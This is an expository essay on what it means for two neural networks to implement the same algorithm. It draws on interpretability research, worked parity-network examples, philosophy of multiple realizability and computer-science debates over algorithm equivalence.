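# When two neural networks count as implementing the same algorithm

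## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by training. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts these numbers until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. The steps from input to answer depend on the final numbers, so two networks can learn the same task and give the same answers by different steps. Such networks compute the same function, meaning the same mapping from inputs to outputs, and are called extensionally equivalent. They may or may not run the same algorithm, which here means the steps and intermediate values by which a system computes a function, described apart from the details of any one machine.

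Knowing when two networks implement the same algorithm could save work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Such explanations take a lot of time and resources, and larger networks require more of both. Sun and Toneva (2026) suggest in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that if a small model works the same way as a large one, an analysis of the small model covers both. They tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models of many sizes, using sentences in which John gives Mary a drink and the model has to supply Mary's name. Their test put the version with 2.8 billion adjustable numbers in the same class as the version with 160 million, which agrees with earlier work on the two models. For that one task, it might be enough to analyse the small model. How useful this shortcut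 is depends on what "works the same way" means.

The universality hypothesis is a broader form of the same hope. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states it as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." In the paper, a feature is a neuron or combination of neurons that responds to some property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. The paper's examples are from four image-recognition networks with different architectures. All four contained curve detectors, which respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse detail.

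Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two different features, such as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, can fire on many of the same pictures. Better evidence would show that the same features, not just correlated ones, appear across several layers of several models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. They wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the concern that if small networks trained on the same task can learn circuits with nothing in common, a single large language model may contain many unrelated circuits for one task.

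Since 2020 researchers have split the hypothesis into several versions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate a weak form, on which models converge on algorithms, from a strong form, on which their internal representations converge too, and they judge the weak form better supported. *What, Where, and How* (2026) divides the hypothesis differently. It compares two language models for program code and finds that the same concepts have their own circuitry in both, but that the processing happens at different depths and the circuits build up differently over the layers. Two models are too few to tell which difference in their training or design is responsible. The result does show that, even for a single pair of networks, whether circuits count as universal can depend on which of these properties is compared.

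### Weights, activations, circuits and interventions

A network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. Training adjusts the weights, which no longer change once it ends. The number a unit produces is its activation, which changes with the network's input.

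Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is four bits, x1 to x4. One unit in the first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has weight +1 on x1 and −1 on x2 and replaces any negative sum with zero, so its activation is max(0, x1 − x2). A neighbouring unit has the signs reversed, so its activation is max(0, x2 − x1). Both activations are 0 when the two bits are equal, and one of them is 1 when the bits differ. The pair of activations is therefore a representation (a pattern by which the network encodes information) of whether x1 and x2 differ. Two more units do the same for x3 and x4. The remaining units combine the two comparisons, and the output is above zero exactly when one pair of bits matches and the other does not, that is, when the number of ones is odd.

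A network's computational graph has a node for every unit and an arrow wherever one unit feeds another. The nodes can also be larger than single units. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, analysts often use attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position. Each of these components adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, and later components read from it. Barez and colleagues define a circuit, in the current sense, as a part of the computational graph whose components jointly contribute to some behaviour.

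Reading activations shows what information is present in a network, but not whether that information affects the output, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) stress in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. To find out, researchers intervene by forcing an internal variable or activation to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run. Geiger and colleagues describe these interventions using causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule that computes each from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable would have for a different input.

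On the input 1,0,1,1, the four-bit network's first two hidden activations are 1 and 0, because the first two bits differ. On 0,0,1,1, both are 0. If we copy those zeros into the run on 1,0,1,1, the output falls from a positive number to zero, which indicates an even number of ones. We would expect this result if those two activations encode the comparison of x1 with x2 and the rest of the network uses it.

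### Where an algorithm sits among levels of description

The usual scheme for distinguishing an algorithm from what it computes and what it runs on comes from David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four nearly independent levels at which to describe the nervous system: the nature of a computation, the algorithms for it, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. The version that became standard has three levels. The top level is what a system computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds because addition is the right way to combine prices. The middle level is a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on it, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the physical device, which might be gears, transistors or a child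 with a pencil.

To say that two networks implement the same algorithm is to make a claim about the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three levels. Extensional equivalence, which means computing the same input-output function, belongs to the computational level above it. In neural networks, the weights and units take the place of hardware at the bottom level, and two networks might differ in their weights and units but still implement the same algorithm. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realizability.

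Marr's middle level includes both the representation and the steps, because which steps work depends on the representation. Carrying, for example, works for decimal or binary numerals but makes no sense for Roman ones. The level also has no fixed amount of detail, which Geiger and colleagues illustrate with the algorithms that train networks. Adam is a more specific version of stochastic gradient descent, with a particular schedule for updating the weights, and a Python program for Adam must specify still more, such as the step size. Two programs can therefore both implement stochastic gradient descent when only one of them implements Adam. Any comparison requires choosing a level of description, which determines how much detail to keep.

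### Three networks for the parity of four bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Here are three networks that compute it for four bits. Network A goes from left to right and keeps a running parity, which it flips at every 1. Network B works as a tree, taking the parity of the first two bits and of the last two, then combining the results. Network C also goes from left to right, but it counts the 1s and checks at the end whether the count is odd. On the input 1,0,1,1, they proceed as follows.

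| Network | Intermediate values | Last step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, running parity | 1, 1, 0 after the first three bits | flip 0 to 1 for the fourth bit | 1 |
| B, tree of pairs | 1 for bits 1 and 2; 0 for bits 3 and 4 | 1 and 0 differ | 1 |
| C, running count | 1, 1, 2, 3 after each bit | 3 is odd | 1 |

All three give the same output on all sixteen possible inputs. The small network of Geiger and colleagues is a working example of B.

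If the intermediate values of C are counts, A and C do not run the same algorithm. After the third bit, C holds a 2 and A holds a 0. C's value distinguishes "two ones so far" from "none so far", and A's value does not. However, reducing each of C's running counts modulo 2, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 2, turns the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3 into 1, 1, 0, 1. This is A's running parity at every step.

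A's parity equals C's count mod 2 at every step, whatever the input. If c is the count so far and x is the next bit, C moves to c + x, while A moves from its parity p to (p + x) mod 2. Both networks start at zero, and if p equals c mod 2 before a step, it still does afterward. The match also holds under interventions. Changing C's third count from 2 to 1 makes the final count 2, so the output becomes 0. Changing A's third parity from 0 to 1 has the same effect, because the fourth bit flips it back to 0. Changing C's third count from 2 to 0 leaves the output unchanged and requires no change in A, because both counts correspond to the same parity.

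The agreement depends on C counting one bit at a time. A version of C that adds all four bits in a single step has no running count. Reducing its values modulo 2 gives only the final answer, and nothing inside it matches A's intermediate parities.

No reduction of network B's values can make it match A, because only A has a variable for the parity of the first three bits and only B has one for the parity of the last two. Both networks fit a coarser description, in which the only intermediate value is the parity of the first two bits, which is then combined with x3 and x4 to give the output. C also fits this description once its second count is reduced modulo 2, so all three networks do the same thing when described this way.

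The differences can show up in behaviour when the inputs change. *ALTA* (2024) presents a compiler that turns short symbolic programs into transformer weights. One of its parity programs flips a bit position by position, like A. Another totals the ones in a single step and then looks up whether the total is odd, like the all-at-once version of C. Both are always right as compiled, but they generalise differently when a network has to learn them from strings of at most 20 bits. A network that learns the counting program has no rule for totals above those in its training data, so it fails on strings with more ones, though it can handle longer strings with few ones. A version of the bit-flipping program that refers to neighbouring positions instead of absolute ones generalises to any length. Transformers given the usual training, on only inputs and correct answers, failed like the counting program.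 Their failure is consistent with counting, but this behavioural evidence doesn't show that there is a count inside the network.

Li and colleagues examined the internals of language models they had trained to follow a sequence of reorderings of three or five objects and report the resulting order. Two possible methods resemble A and B. A model could compose the reorderings one at a time from the left, or it could combine neighbouring stretches in a tree, so that the stretch covered doubles with each layer. The researchers found no evidence of the left-to-right method. Some models showed the signs of the tree, while others first computed a parity (whether the total number of swaps was odd or even) and used a tree-like procedure for the rest. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different kinds of model, and the models without the parity shortcut generally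 did better on longer sequences. Li and colleagues call these signs necessary but not sufficient, since a model that shows them could still be doing something more complicated.

### Candidate criteria

Four criteria for "same algorithm" recur in the literature. From the strictest to the loosest, they are:

1. Same weights. The two networks have identical architectures and identical numbers in every place. This rules out pairs that nobody would want to tell apart. Swap the first two hidden units of the four-bit network, along with their connections, and the weights change while the computation stays as it was. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) makes the general point that permuting, scaling or rotating can alter what individual neurons do and leave the algorithm alone.
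2. Same computational graph. The same nodes feed one another in the same pattern and perform the same operations. A and B fail, since one is a chain and the other a tree. A and C have similar chains, but A flips a bit where C adds, so they pass only if the wiring counts and the operations do not.
3. Same high-level causal model. Some simpler causal model describes both networks and correctly predicts what happens under interventions on either, a relation known as causal abstraction. A and C pass with running parities as the variables and fail with running counts.
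4. Same function. The outputs agree on every input. A, B and C all pass.

The third criterion's strictness depends on how detailed the causal model is, and Sun and Toneva describe the two extremes. If the model has a single variable that holds the network's whole output, every extensionally equivalent pair shares it, and the criterion requires only that the networks compute the same function. If the model has a variable for every neuron, with operations as primitive as multiplication and addition, the criterion is almost as strict as requiring the same computational graph. The algorithms people have in mind when they compare networks lie somewhere in between, where the choice of detail can change the verdict. For example, the parity networks A and B share a model whose only intermediate variable is the parity of the first two bits, but they share no model that includes the parity of the first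 three.

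## Philosophical arguments about levels of description and multiple realizability

In the 1960s philosophers of mind faced the same choice about level of detail when they asked whether animals with very different brains could be in the same mental state. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), first published in 1967, argued that they could, against the view that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. For that view to be true, some physical-chemical state must occur in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and be impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells into nearly identical structures, so evolution might also have produced the same physical basis for pain in different lineages. But the view has to hold for every mental state,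 so a single exception would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was one, such as hunger having different physical bases in mammals and octopuses.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. He described an organism by a machine table, which gives the probabilities of the next internal state and of each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. The table identifies states only by how they lead to one another and to behaviour, not by what they are made of. On this view, two neural networks that fit the same table have the same functional organization, however much their weights differ.

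Putnam also noted that more than one table can fit a single system. One table for network C, the parity network that keeps a running count of ones, has five states for the counts 0 to 4, and another has two states for even and odd. Only the two-state table fits network A, which keeps a running parity. So on Putnam's account, asking whether A and C have the same organization makes sense only after choosing a table.

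### Keeping the grain fixed

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (conference paper 1997, journal article 1999), Bechtel and Mundale objected that Putnam's argument uses two grains of description, a coarse one for psychological states and a fine one for brains. Hunger counts as the same state in humans and octopuses only if we describe it coarsely, for example by saying that both animals look for food. If we describe hunger as finely as the brains, it differs too, since the two animals seek different foods in different ways and under different conditions. Much of the difference between the brains also disappears if we describe them as coarsely as hunger.

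Bechtel and Mundale pointed out that neuroscientists routinely treat different brains as alike. Korbinian Brodmann drew on 55 species for his early twentieth-century map of the cortex and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. Imaging studies fit people's brains to common coordinates and average the activity, which would obscure the results if people's brains had little in common. This is good evidence about humans and other mammals but much weaker evidence about octopuses. Bechtel and Mundale also limited their conclusion to organic life, so it doesn't settle how much two trained networks have in common.

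The point about grain still applies to networks. Suppose someone claims that A and C run the same algorithm but implement it differently. This claim uses a coarser description for the algorithms than for the implementations. The algorithms are the same if we record only whether the number of ones so far is even or odd at each step, while the implementations differ because C's stored value distinguishes two ones from none. If we use the finer description for both, the algorithms also differ, because A tracks parity and C counts. If we use the coarser description for both, C's 0, 2 and 4 merge into a single value, so the stored values also match.

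The same check applies to claims of difference. The claim that A and B compute the same function by different algorithms also uses two descriptions. Merging values doesn't remove this difference, because A and B have different variables, and B, the tree of pairs, has none for the parity of the first three bits. Whether A and C differ, by contrast, depends on how finely we divide the values of a variable they share.

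Coarse descriptions can still be legitimate, since any description of an algorithm is coarser than the network that runs it. The mistake is to change the grain halfway through a comparison. For example, an analyst might say that two language models share a circuit because both have attention heads that copy names, then deny that a third model has it because its heads are in different layers. Bechtel and Mundale add that it makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same until we know what the comparison is for. If an analyst wants to apply an explanation of a small model to a large one, the two models need to match in everything the explanation mentions, which may or may not include the layer.

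It is less clear what a coarser grain means for the physical system. *What is “the grain problem”?*, a post on a philosophy blog, points out that vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision form an obvious series from coarse to fine, and raises the question of what the corresponding series for brains would be. In a network, weights, neurons, heads and layers form a series of larger and larger parts, which isn't the same as a series of coarser descriptions. For example, merging C's counts into even and odd makes the description coarser without making any part bigger.

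### Which differences count

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), asked how different two things must be to count as different realizers. In their phrase, multiple realizers have to be "differently the same", and they give four conditions for this. One classification must put the two things in the same kind, and another must put them in different kinds. The features that separate them in the second classification must be among those that put them together in the first. The difference must also be distinct from the ordinary variation among members of their shared kind.

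Polger and Shapiro argue that two corkscrews with handles of different colours aren't multiple realizers, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Handle length does matter, but they count a small difference in length as ordinary variation. In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* they say the same of two crows' wings with different numbers of feathers. A harder case comes from experiments that rewired ferrets' brains so that the auditory cortex processed visual information. According to a review by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Polger and Shapiro hold that even this isn't multiple realization, because the rewired auditory cortex and the normal visual cortex don't work in relevantly different ways.

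By these standards, many differences between networks are minor. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections is like changing the colour of a corkscrew's handle. Networks from two training runs that have slightly different weights but compute in the same steps are more like corkscrews with slightly different handles. We don't need multiple realizability to describe either case, because the networks are two examples of one kind. A and B are a better candidate for multiple realization, because they differ in the steps they use to compute parity, and those steps are what make each of them a parity network.

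The fourth condition is hard to apply to a single pair of networks. Judging whether a difference is ordinary variation requires knowing how much networks of that kind usually vary, and measuring that takes many training runs.

### Strong equivalence and primitive operations

Psychologists who model thinking as computation need to know when a program goes through the same steps as a person, since a program can give the same answers through different steps. Zenon Pylyshyn called a match in steps strong equivalence. His account of it depends on a fixed set of primitive operations, which he called the functional architecture. In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (Pylyshyn, 1984), a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, he wrote that "there is no neutral way to describe a cognitive process", because every algorithm presupposes such a set.

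For example, a machine that can fetch a symbol by its address can look up a table entry by going straight to that address. A Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols along a tape, can only imitate the fetch by combining several of its own operations. For Pylyshyn, the imitated machine is then the one that runs the algorithm directly. Similarly, a LISP program can fetch the first item on a list, and *Marr's Three Levels* notes that the program leaves open how the computer stores the list or finds the item. Two computers that store the list or find the item differently still go through the same steps if fetching the first item counts as one step.

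If a network's primitive operations are multiplication, addition and the rule each unit applies to its sum, almost any difference in weights or wiring is a difference in the steps. If copying a word from an earlier position counts as a single operation, many more pairs of networks count as strongly equivalent. Pylyshyn quotes a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon about both extremes. When the operations are too large, the real problem-solving may happen inside one of them, where the model doesn't explain it. When they are too small, each step looks arbitrary because a higher-level plan determines it.

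Pylyshyn wanted evidence to settle which operations count as primitive. An operation isn't primitive if it passes through intermediate states that themselves represent something. People who think aloud while solving a problem sometimes report such states. Errors can also reveal them. To explain children's subtraction mistakes, for example, researchers had to posit many small rules and procedures. Another of Pylyshyn's tests is that a primitive operation shouldn't change depending on what the person believes or wants. These tests can reveal smaller steps within an operation but can't rule them out.

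Response times provide another kind of evidence. Pylyshyn defined a relation called complexity equivalence, which experimenters can investigate through measures such as reaction time. He thought it was perhaps somewhat weaker than the intuitive idea of the same algorithm. Such measures might distinguish the two parity networks. A 64-bit version of A needs 64 steps, one for each bit. A 64-bit version of B needs only six rounds if it can combine all the pairs in a round at once, because each round halves the number of values. Doubling the input to 128 bits doubles A's time but adds only one round to B's.

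However, if B can combine only one pair at a time, it needs 63 operations for 64 bits, and its running time grows almost exactly like A's. Timing therefore separates the two algorithms only if we already know what the machine can do in one step. A transformer's wall-clock time is even less informative, since each prediction passes through the same number of layers whether the problem is easy or hard. The closest substitute is to measure how much of the problem the network has solved by each layer, as Li and colleagues did to look for signs of a tree-like method.

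*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* concludes more generally that research into the procedures people use in thinking has to be done together with research into the brain processes that carry them out. This advice is easier to follow for neural networks, since researchers can record and change every activation.

### The 1985 exchange over connectionist models

In 1985 psychologists argued over whether a neural network could count as a rival to an ordinary psychological theory. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed a network model of memory in which each memory is a pattern spread over many units, whereas John Morton's well-known logogen model gave each word its own detector. Donald Broadbent replied in *A question of levels* (1985). As Rumelhart and McClelland describe his argument, he accepted that memory is probably distributed but held that this concerns only the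 physical implementation, and that psychology deals with Marr's top level, the level of what a system computes. He also pointed out that a system with localized storage can compute anything a distributed system can.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, where both their model and Morton's belong. Two sorting methods can produce the same sorted list while their running times grow at very different rates as the list gets longer. Psychologists care about such differences, and about how performance holds up under noise. So a distributed network and a network with one unit per word could compute the same function and still be competing accounts of memory, whereas on Broadbent's view they would differ only in implementation.

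Other critics compared the logogen model to a program in the high-level language Pascal, and the distributed model to the low-level code that a compiler makes from it. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this comparison misleading. The two programs match exactly only because someone wrote the Pascal version first and compiled it, and most programs written directly in low-level code would have no exact Pascal counterpart. They preferred a comparison with physics, where Newton's mechanics is a good approximation to quantum theory over a wide range but fails outside it. In a distributed model, something like half a logogen can emerge from the interactions of the units, which the logogen model rules out because each word must have a whole number of logogens.

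This is a useful warning when comparing trained networks. When a compiler such as ALTA turns a symbolic program into weights, an exact high-level description exists because the program came first. Nobody writes such a program for a network that learns from examples, so the best algorithmic description of it may be only approximately true, and two networks that fit the same description may depart from it in different places.

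### Can any object implement any computation?

The arguments so far assume that a system either implements a given computation or doesn't. Putnam came to doubt this, and in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument using a rock.

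Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside influences such as radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. We can call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s1, in the second s2, and so on up to s7. We then define A as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and B as being in s2, s4 or s6. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. A similar mapping works for any other automaton without inputs. John Searle similarly argued in 1990 and 1992 that, under the right interpretation, his wall is running the word processor WordStar.

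If any mapping is allowed, every pair of objects shares every computation of this kind, so learning that two networks share one tells us nothing. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the more limited claim that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Having the same algorithm would then amount to computing the same function, and A, B and C would not differ computationally.

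Chalmers replied that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. Whenever it was in a state that counts as A, it would have to move to one that counts as B, even if the weather had been different. It would also need states corresponding to the parts of the automaton that this run never reached, with the right transitions between them.

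Chalmers then showed that this requirement is weaker than it looks. A physical system can meet it for every automaton without inputs if the system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where it is set. Each dial setting gives a new series of states, which can be assigned to the automaton states that earlier series missed. For automata with inputs, the system needs the right input-output behaviour, a dial and a complete record of its inputs.

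A parity device that keeps such a record shows why. After the bits 1, 0 and 1, we can read its record as a count of 2, as in C, or as a parity of 0, as in A. After another 1, we can read it as a count of 3 or a parity of 1. Both readings are correct for every sequence, so the device implements both automata, although it neither counts nor tracks parity. Chalmers's own example is a machine that always outputs zero. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements an automaton that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

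### Machines whose states have parts

Chalmers concluded that finite-state automata are the wrong kind of description because their states have no internal structure. He proposed combinatorial state automata instead, in which each state is a list of components and a rule for each component determines its next value from the components' current values and the input. To implement such a machine, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values.

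Having each region keep its own record of the inputs no longer helps much, because the region's next state then depends only on that record and the new input, while the automaton will usually require it to depend on the other components as well. If we combine one region's state with states of the other regions from different runs, the next state will generally be wrong. A false implementation could avoid this by having every region copy the full contents of all the others at every step. With three regions, the records triple in length each time, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers thought that no real system could do this, and that even a hypothetical system that did shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition but left the details open.

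On Chalmers's account, whether networks A and B implement the same automaton has a definite answer once someone specifies the automaton, so they can share one automaton and not another. Chalmers accepted that a system implements many automata at once and that our purposes determine which one we ask about, but whether the system implements that automaton is still an objective matter. Shagrir argues that, on the available theories, a single system could implement several different complex automata at the same time. If so, two networks might share one complex computation and differ in another, and finding the match wouldn't rule out the difference.

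Some philosophers reject parts of the account. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop disputes the appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers credits Tim Maudlin with the related worry that blocking a connection that is idle during a run changes which computation the system implements, without changing anything that happens in the run. Maudlin was concerned with whether this could affect conscious experience. The consequence seems acceptable for comparing algorithms, since a program with a missing branch is a different program even when nobody uses the branch. Miłkowski objects that Chalmers's model of computation is too limited for cognitive science and that a theory of implementation must also describe the causal structure of the physical machine.

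The requirement of separate regions is a bigger problem for neural networks. Chalmers suspected it was too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can move a value to a different place while a program runs. Trained networks often spread several pieces of information over the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the analyst redefine a network's variables before looking for the algorithm, for example by treating combinations of neurons as single variables. This again raises the question of which mappings to allow.

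They illustrate the problem with a circuit that receives two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Their circuit checks the first pair but works out the final answer directly from all four objects, so none of its parts checks the second pair. We can still calculate the second pair's result, which equals the first pair's if the final answer is yes and is the opposite if the answer is no. If we treat this calculated value as a variable, the circuit passes as an implementation of the obvious algorithm. But changing the first pair's result without changing the second's requires replacing whole rules in the circuit instead of overwriting a single value.

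Without limits on such redefinitions, a conclusion like Putnam's follows, since a 2025 theorem shows that under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues don't regard this as fatal, because even a strange mapping shows which changes to the network would have which effects. They want stricter limits when the aim is to predict behaviour on new inputs. If a network really compares each pair, it should be able to handle a new kind of object once it can tell whether two of them match. A mapping that has little to do with how the network works gives no reason to expect this.

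## Why computer science has no agreed definition of the same algorithm

Moschovakis (2021) reports in *Elementary recursive algorithms* that the people who create and study algorithms have no generally accepted definition of them. Their problem seems easier than the one for neural networks, because they can read a program's source code and its programming language settles which operations count as basic. The logician Richard Shore once posed the problem of finding a definition. He wanted a relation that would group programs that express the same algorithm, perhaps in different languages, and separate programs that merely compute the same function. He called this problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no such relation exists.

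The usual proposal, which goes back at least to Robin Milner in 1971, is that an algorithm is a class of equivalent programs. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, gives the example of a professor who teaches an algorithm and asks the students to program it. The students write different programs, but all of them implement the same algorithm. Frege defined each number similarly, so that 42 is the class of all sets with 42 members.

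For the classes not to overlap, the relation between programs must be transitive, meaning that if P is equivalent to Q and Q to R, then P is equivalent to R. Many relations meet this condition. Under the strictest, no two different programs are equivalent, so adding a comment to a program creates a new algorithm. Under the loosest, all programs that compute the same function are equivalent, so quicksort and mergesort, two ways of sorting a list, are the same algorithm. What people mean by "the same algorithm" is somewhere between these extremes.

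### Euclid's algorithm by division and by subtraction

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two numbers. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until a division leaves no remainder. Euclid's own version was closer to repeated subtraction, which subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Blass and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. The three versions proceed as follows on 48 and 18.

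| Version | Successive pairs | Why it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Division | 48, 18 → 18, 12 → 12, 6 | 6 divides 12 exactly |
| Subtraction | 48, 18 → 30, 18 → 18, 12 → 12, 6 → 6, 6 | the numbers are equal |
| Nearest multiple | 48, 18 → 18, 6 | 6 divides 18 exactly |

All three versions give 6. The subtraction version goes through every pair in the division version, plus some extra ones, so we could see it as the same algorithm in smaller steps. But it is slower, and a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide can carry it out. The nearest-multiple version shares no intermediate pair with the division version here, because the multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, and the difference is already 6. People still call all three the Euclidean algorithm.

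We might try to settle the matter by translating the division and subtraction versions into a simple common language, such as instructions for a Turing machine. Suppose the machine writes numbers in unary, so that 48 is a row of 48 strokes. It has no instruction for division, so the most natural way for it to find the remainder of 48 divided by 18 is to remove 18 strokes, then another 18, and stop because only 12 are left. The subtraction version already does this, so both versions become the same program. The translation therefore removes the difference between them before anyone has argued that the difference is unimportant. A programmer could keep the programs different by making the machine convert the numbers to decimal and do long division, but then we would have to ask whether the conversion changes the algorithm.

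Blass and colleagues therefore compare programs written as Gurevich's abstract state machines, which can express each algorithm at its own level of detail. The programmer can choose whether taking a remainder is one step or many. This keeps the two versions of Euclid's algorithm distinct as programs but leaves open whether they are the same algorithm. As with Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, the answer depends on what counts as one step.

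### Opinions and purposes

Blass and colleagues point out that competent people disagree about such cases. If someone invents an algorithm and someone else modifies it, the inventor is more likely than the modifier to say the two versions are really the same. Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, consider this a weak argument that a precise definition is impossible, because people are bound to disagree while there isn't one.

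It is harder to dismiss the argument that one person needs different answers for different purposes. Suppose we have a program for a function g and another for a function f. Both run in linear time, which means that their running time is proportional to the length of the input. Both also need only logarithmic space, so their working memory grows very slowly as the input gets longer. There are two ways to combine them to compute f(g(x)):

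- Compute g(x), store it, and run the program for f on the result. This takes linear time, but storing g(x) generally takes linear space.
- Start the program for f immediately. Whenever it needs a character of g(x), run the program for g to produce that character, then forget it. This takes only logarithmic space, but the time is generally quadratic, so doubling the length of the input makes the program about four times slower.

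Someone fitting the program into a small device would treat these as different algorithms. Someone with a large computer and short inputs might call the difference an implementation detail. A mathematician extending Euclid's algorithm from numbers to polynomials may not care about time or memory, but will care that each remainder is smaller than the divisor. These differing needs are a good argument against using a single relation for all purposes, but they don't rule out a precise relation for one purpose.

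### Chains of small changes

Even for one person with one purpose, judgements of sameness may not be transitive. Quicksort chooses an element of the list, called the pivot, puts smaller elements before it and larger ones after it, and then sorts each part in the same way. A common variant uses the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five elements for the first pivot instead of three looks like a minor adjustment, and so does using seven instead of five. For a list of 101 elements, after 49 such adjustments the first pivot is the median of the whole list. Finding that median is practically as hard as sorting the list, so few people would still call the program quicksort.

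If no adjustment changes the algorithm, transitivity implies that the programs at both ends of the chain express the same algorithm. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say which adjustment changes the algorithm, and there seems to be no good reason to pick one over another. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, after the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap.

Another chain connects two algorithms that have separate names. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion (putting each paper into its place among those already sorted), and merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if every stack contains one paper, and insertion sort if one stack contains all the papers. For a fixed number of papers, changing the stack size in small steps turns one algorithm into the other. Yet for 100 papers, insertion sort can need 4,950 comparisons,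 while mergesort never needs more than 700.

These chains show that people's judgements don't form an equivalence relation, though a precise relation may still be useful. For example, we could call two sorting programs equivalent if they make the same comparisons in the same order on every list. This relation is transitive, but it separates quicksort with a median of three from quicksort with a median of five, which most people would consider the same algorithm. Like people's judgements, comparisons of networks that allow small errors may not be transitive, because the errors can add up along a chain.

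### Precise definitions for particular kinds of program

Yanofsky starts with changes to a program that almost everyone would accept, such as swapping the order of two unrelated processes, merging two unrelated loops, or moving one pass of a loop outside it. Two programs are equivalent if a series of these changes turns one into the other. Under these rules, a program for network A (the running parity) that loops over all four bits expresses the same algorithm as one that loops over three and then handles the fourth. Turning A into B (the tree of pairs) also requires a rule that grouping bits differently doesn't change their parity, and the list has no such rule. Yanofsky doubts that the list is final and calls the choice of changes subjective. The list also covers only programs for primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using only loops whose number of passes is known before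 they start.

Gurevich's behavioural equivalence requires two abstract state machines to have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving from one state to the next. This is very strict in some ways, since renaming a variable violates it, but it doesn't depend on anything that happens within a step. Blass and colleagues describe a program that follows a path down a decision tree and looks up seven values on the way. Another program looks up all 63 yes-or-no values in the tree and has a separate case for each of their 2^63 combinations. If each program does this in a single step, they are behaviourally equivalent. To distinguish them, the programmer has to record the lookups in the states.

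Two machines, even with different states, are bisimilar if we can pair their states so that the starting states are paired, paired states give the same output, and any further input leads from paired states to paired states. Networks A and C pass this test if we pair each of C's counts with its remainder after division by 2. However, Yanofsky places bisimilarity at the loose extreme, next to computing the same function. For deterministic machines, being bisimilar and computing the same function coincide if only the outputs have to agree. We can make the test stricter by requiring some intermediate values to agree too, but then we have to choose which ones.

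Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, objects to identifying algorithms with machines. Mergesort sorts the two halves of a list and merges the results. A machine might sort the left half first, the right half first, or both at once, and there is no good reason to call only one of these machines mergesort. Moschovakis holds that the recursive equations for sorting and merging define the algorithm, and that machines that simulate these equations implement it. The equations alone imply that mergesort needs at most 700 comparisons to sort 100 papers, so this limit applies to every implementation.

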